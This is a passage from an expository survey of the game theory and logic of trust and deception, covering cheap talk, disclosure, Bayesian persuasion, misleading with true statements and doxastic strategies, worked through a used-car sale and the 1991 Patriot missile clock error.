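In Liau's logic, a hearer who trusts a speaker on a statement, and believes that she has made it, believes the statement. If belief means certainty, this is the case t = 1, the only value at which 1/(2 − t) equals 1. For any smaller t, Bob gives Ann's statement a probability below 1, and whether he should buy depends on the price. At a price of 6 he could buy without trusting her at all, while at 9 he would need t to be at least 6/7. He can trust her enough to pay 7 but not enough to pay 9, and an operator that is only true or false can't express this difference.

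The logic still represents that Ann knows whether the car is sound, that Bob knows she knows, and that he can't tell an honest "sound" from a lie. Ann's motive for lying comes from the payoffs, and t gives the weight Bob should put on her word.

It is harder to say how Bob could estimate t. Suppose he hears that Ann called her last car sound, and that it was. Under the assumptions above, this is no evidence either way, because a dishonest Ann would also have called a sound car sound. An admitted fault would prove her honest, since dishonest sellers never admit one. But a dishonest dealer with many cars might well admit a fault in a cheap one to get a better price for an expensive one later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) studies this kind of problem, using models in which people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and sometimes gain by exploiting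 that reputation.

### Cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send and the sender can lie at will. Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced a model in which the sender knows a number and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible numbers into ranges and reports only which range contains the true one. For example, an adviser who wants a slightly larger budget than the manager does might credibly report that costs are "high" but could not credibly report an exact figure.

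A small penalty for lying can also make messages informative, as *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* shows for its own model. In the sale, suppose that a trade association fines Ann an amount c whenever she calls a faulty car sound, whether or not she sells it. If c is above 6, she never lies. If c is below 6, there is an equilibrium in which she lies about a faulty car with probability 3/5. Hearing "sound" then raises Bob's probability that the car is sound to 5/8, which leaves him indifferent between buying and not buying, and he buys with probability c/6. Ann is also indifferent about lying when her car is faulty, because her expected gain from the lie, 6 · c/6, equals the fine. Even a fine of 0.60 therefore allows some sales, though Bob buys only one time in ten when he hears "sound".

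*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose that Ann can show Bob a genuine certificate if her car is sound, or say nothing. She shows the certificate if the car is sound, so Bob infers from silence that it is faulty. With many grades of quality, the owner of the best car discloses, then the owner of the best remaining car does so to avoid having it taken for a worse one, and so on until silence implies the lowest grade. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes a furnace salesman who displays a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. By the same reasoning, a buyer should be suspicious of whatever the chart leaves out.

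The argument assumes both that Ann cannot lie and that Bob knows that she knows the condition of her car, which is the formula K_b(K_a s ∨ K_a ¬s) from the first section. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that disclosure can fail when the receiver doubts that the sender is informed. Let k be the probability that Ann knows whether her car is sound, and suppose that she can prove it is sound if she knows that it is. A silent Ann either knows that the car is faulty or does not know its condition, so the probability that her car is sound is (1 − k)/(2 − k). At a price of 5.50, Bob buys from a silent Ann if k is at most 2/9, so an Ann who knows that her car is faulty can then sell it by saying nothing.

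In Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead chooses in advance how to produce the information, and can't distort or conceal the result. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. An incriminating result makes guilt exactly 50 per cent likely, so the judge convicts all the incriminated defendants, who are 60 per cent of the total, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

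Ann can use the same method in the sale. Before she knows anything about the car, she chooses a test that passes every sound car and 3/5 of the faulty ones. If the car passes, Bob's probability that it is sound rises to 5/8 and he buys it. He sees the same mixture of true and false reports as he would if exactly 2/5 of sellers were honest.

| Rules | Probability of a sale at 7 | Ann's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
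|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, no honest sellers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifiable disclosure, and Ann surely knows | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Persuasion with a test chosen in advance | 4/5 | 2.8 | 0 |

Persuasion gives Bob true information about the odds, and he uses it correctly. He still gains nothing on average, because Ann chose the test so that a pass would be only just good enough to persuade him.

The commitment is a strong assumption, since Ann would alter a bad result if she could. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) presents a substitute for senders who want the same action whatever the facts. The sender repeats an experiment as often as she can and reveals only the outcome that suits her best. For a suitable experiment, this gives the receiver the same distribution of beliefs as full commitment would. For example, Ann could use a stricter test that passes every sound car but only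 about 8.8 per cent of faulty ones, run it ten times and show Bob the best result. A faulty car then passes at least once with probability 3/5, as before. Bob is not fooled if he knows about the ten runs, but he will give a pass far too much weight if he thinks she ran the test once.

Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, combine the three cases in one model. With probability ρ, the message follows a rule that the sender announced before learning the facts, and otherwise it follows one that she chose privately afterwards. One can also interpret ρ as the probability that she is not an opportunist. If μ is the prior probability of the favourable state, and q the lowest probability at which the receiver acts, messages that the receiver can't verify carry information only when

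```
ρ  ≥  (q − μ) / (q(1 − μ))
```

With μ = 1/2 and q = 5/8, the bound is 2/5, the same as the honesty threshold for Ann.

Lizzeri and colleagues tested the model on 384 students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. As the model predicts, more commitment led senders to convey more information when they could lie, and less when they could only withhold. With full commitment, messages should have been equally informative under both rules, but senders conveyed more when they couldn't lie. The researchers attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they couldn't commit. They also cite earlier experiments on cheap talk in which receivers were more trusting than the theory allows, so in practice Bob may well buy from Ann even if she falls short of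 2/5.

### Misleading someone with the truth

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false. A message is deceptive if it leaves the hearer with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. If Ann falsely says "sound" but Bob ignores everything she says, she lies without deceiving him. If she sells him a faulty car at 5.50 by keeping quiet, she deceives him without lying.

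Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a player who gets the outcome she wants by telling the truth about her own future moves. Their simplest example can be told as a sale in which Ann offers Bob a van or a car. After he picks one, she decides whether to repair it before handing it over.

| Bob takes | Ann repairs it | Ann does not repair it |
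|---|---|---|
| the van | Bob 2, Ann 3 | Bob 0, Ann less than 3 |
| the car | Bob 3, Ann 2 | Bob 1, Ann less than 2 |

Bob doesn't know whether Ann will act in her own interest, so he compares the worst outcome of each choice. The van gives him at least 0 and the car at least 1, so he takes the car. Ann repairs it because that is better for her, and he gets 3 while she gets 2.

Now suppose Ann truthfully tells him beforehand that she would repair the van. The van's guaranteed payoff rises from 0 to 2, which is more than the car's 1, so he takes the van. His guaranteed payoff has risen from 1 to 2, but the payoff he receives has fallen from 3 to 2. Ann now gets 3.

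Bob knows strictly more than before, and everything he has learned is true. He is worse off because he learned about the van but not about the car. If Ann had also told him that she would repair the car, he would have taken it. If he had known her payoffs and that she was rational, he could have worked this out himself by backward induction, and he would have learned nothing from her statement.

The example works even if Bob is not extremely cautious. If he assigns probability p to Ann repairing the car, he expects 1 + 2p from taking it, so her statement about the van also sways him when p is below 1/2. But if Bob reasons about probabilities, he might ask why she mentioned only the van, just as a buyer asks why a seller shows no certificate. The cautious player in Artemov and Prud'homme's model deletes the outcomes that a disclosure rules out and draws no conclusion from what the other player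 leaves unsaid.

To change Bob's choice, the disclosure also has to rule out his worst outcome from taking the van. In a variant of the example, the payoffs of 0 and 2 are swapped, so the move Ann prefers after Bob takes the van gives him 0. Disclosing that move still leaves him guaranteed only 0 from the van, so he takes the car as before.

The main theorem covers longer games in which Bob and Ann move alternately, Bob first, with n decisions each and two options at every decision, so there are 4^n possible endings. Bob works backward from the end to find the payoff he can guarantee at each node. At his own nodes he expects to choose the option with the higher guarantee, and at Ann's he assumes the worse result unless she has disclosed her move. A path through the tree is called possible if, once Ann has disclosed all her moves along it, staying on the path guarantees Bob strictly more than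 leaving it at each of his nodes. By the theorem, Ann can bring about any possible path with at most n disclosures.

The proof follows almost directly from the definition of a possible path. Ann discloses her moves along the path, of which there are at most n. By the definition, Bob then prefers to follow the path at each of his nodes, and Ann follows it because she keeps her word. The result is interesting because so few disclosures are needed. When each player makes ten decisions, the game has more than a million endings, and ten true statements are enough to reach any ending that this method can reach.

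The endings that can be reached may be a small share of the total. Suppose that each player has two decisions and that Bob's payoffs at the 16 endings run from 0 to 15, from left to right. The right half guarantees him 10, while the left half can never guarantee him more than 7, even if Ann discloses her moves there. Bob therefore moves right both times whatever she discloses, and Ann can reach any of the four possible endings, where he gets 10, 11, 14 or 15, without saying anything. Disclosure matters more in another of the paper's examples with 16 endings, where two statements raise Bob's guaranteed payoff on the left to 9, compared with 6 on the right. He goes left and gets 9, and Ann gets 15.

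The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Bob compares guaranteed payoffs, and Ann knows that he does.
- Ann's disclosures bind her, so she may have to make a move that she would otherwise have avoided.
- She makes all of them before the game starts.
- No two endings give a player the same payoff, so Bob never has to break a tie.

It doesn't tell Ann which path to choose. The number of candidate paths grows exponentially with the depth of the game, and Artemov and Prud'homme leave open whether there is an efficient way to find her best one.

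In earlier work on knowledge manipulation, as Artemov and Prud'homme recount, Rohit Parikh, Çağıl Taşdemir and Andreas Witzel placed the manipulator outside the game, where he decides what the players know but makes no moves. Artemov also showed in 2009 that a player can influence another by revealing true information about a third player's rationality.

### Strategies that rest on trusted data

Bob's choice of the van could not go wrong, because Ann kept her word. Many plans have no such guarantee and work only if the information behind them is right. Jiang and Naumov (2024), in *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*, call them doxastic strategies. They use the trustworthiness models from the section on trust, in which each world has a set of data variables that are trustworthy there, and add actions that lead from one world to another. The formula [C]_X^T φ means that a group C, having seen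 the data in X and trusting the data in T, believes of some particular joint action that it will bring about φ:

```
w ⊨ [C]_X^T φ   iff   C has a joint action s such that φ is true at v whenever
                      every variable in X has the same value at u as at w,
                      the game can move from u to v when C does s, and
                      every variable in T is trustworthy at both u and v
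```

The same action s must work from every world u that fits the data, so the group believes that it knows which action to take, not merely that a suitable one exists.

Suppose Ann's answer is a data variable m and she has falsely said "sound". The car is sound in some worlds with that answer and faulty in others, but m is trustworthy only in those where the car is sound. Buying the car in those worlds gains Bob 3. So if he trusts m, he has a doxastic strategy for gaining 3, but because the car is actually faulty, he loses 5 when he carries it out. The strategy exists however small t is, because the formula describes what follows from trusting Ann, not whether Bob should trust her.

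Jiang and Naumov's main example is a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush credited the system with intercepting 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. Ten days later, its radar correctly measured the position and velocity of an approaching Scud. To predict where the Scud would be next, the system also needed the time since the measurement. Its clock counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a rounded value of 0.1, which introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After the system had run for more than 100 hours, the radar's and the launcher's clocks differed by about 0.34 seconds, enough time for a Scud to travel over 500 metres. The system looked for the Scud in the wrong place, so it never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers.

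Jiang and Naumov's model simplifies the case to a choice of launch direction. In the actual world, the time variable is not trustworthy. Only one other world has the same readings and trustworthy data, and in that world the chosen launch direction destroys the Scud, so the Patriot battery has a doxastic strategy for destroying it. The battery's belief that it could hit the Scud was true, but its belief about how to do so was mistaken.

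Trust can also concern data that don't exist yet. Jiang and Naumov imagine a body of 25 members voting on a regulation that needs at least 13 votes. A newspaper reports that 10 members will vote for it, 10 will vote against it, and 5 are undecided. Three of the undecided members can expect to pass it by voting yes together, but only if they trust both the newspaper's figures and the eventual vote count. They must also have read the newspaper, because otherwise they have no reason to think that three votes will be enough.

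Contradictory data have the opposite effect. If two trusted clocks show different times, the condition in the definition holds vacuously, as it did for the two thermometers in the section on trust, so every action counts as a doxastic strategy for every goal, even incompatible ones. An agent that acted on such formulas would need to check separately that its trusted data were consistent.
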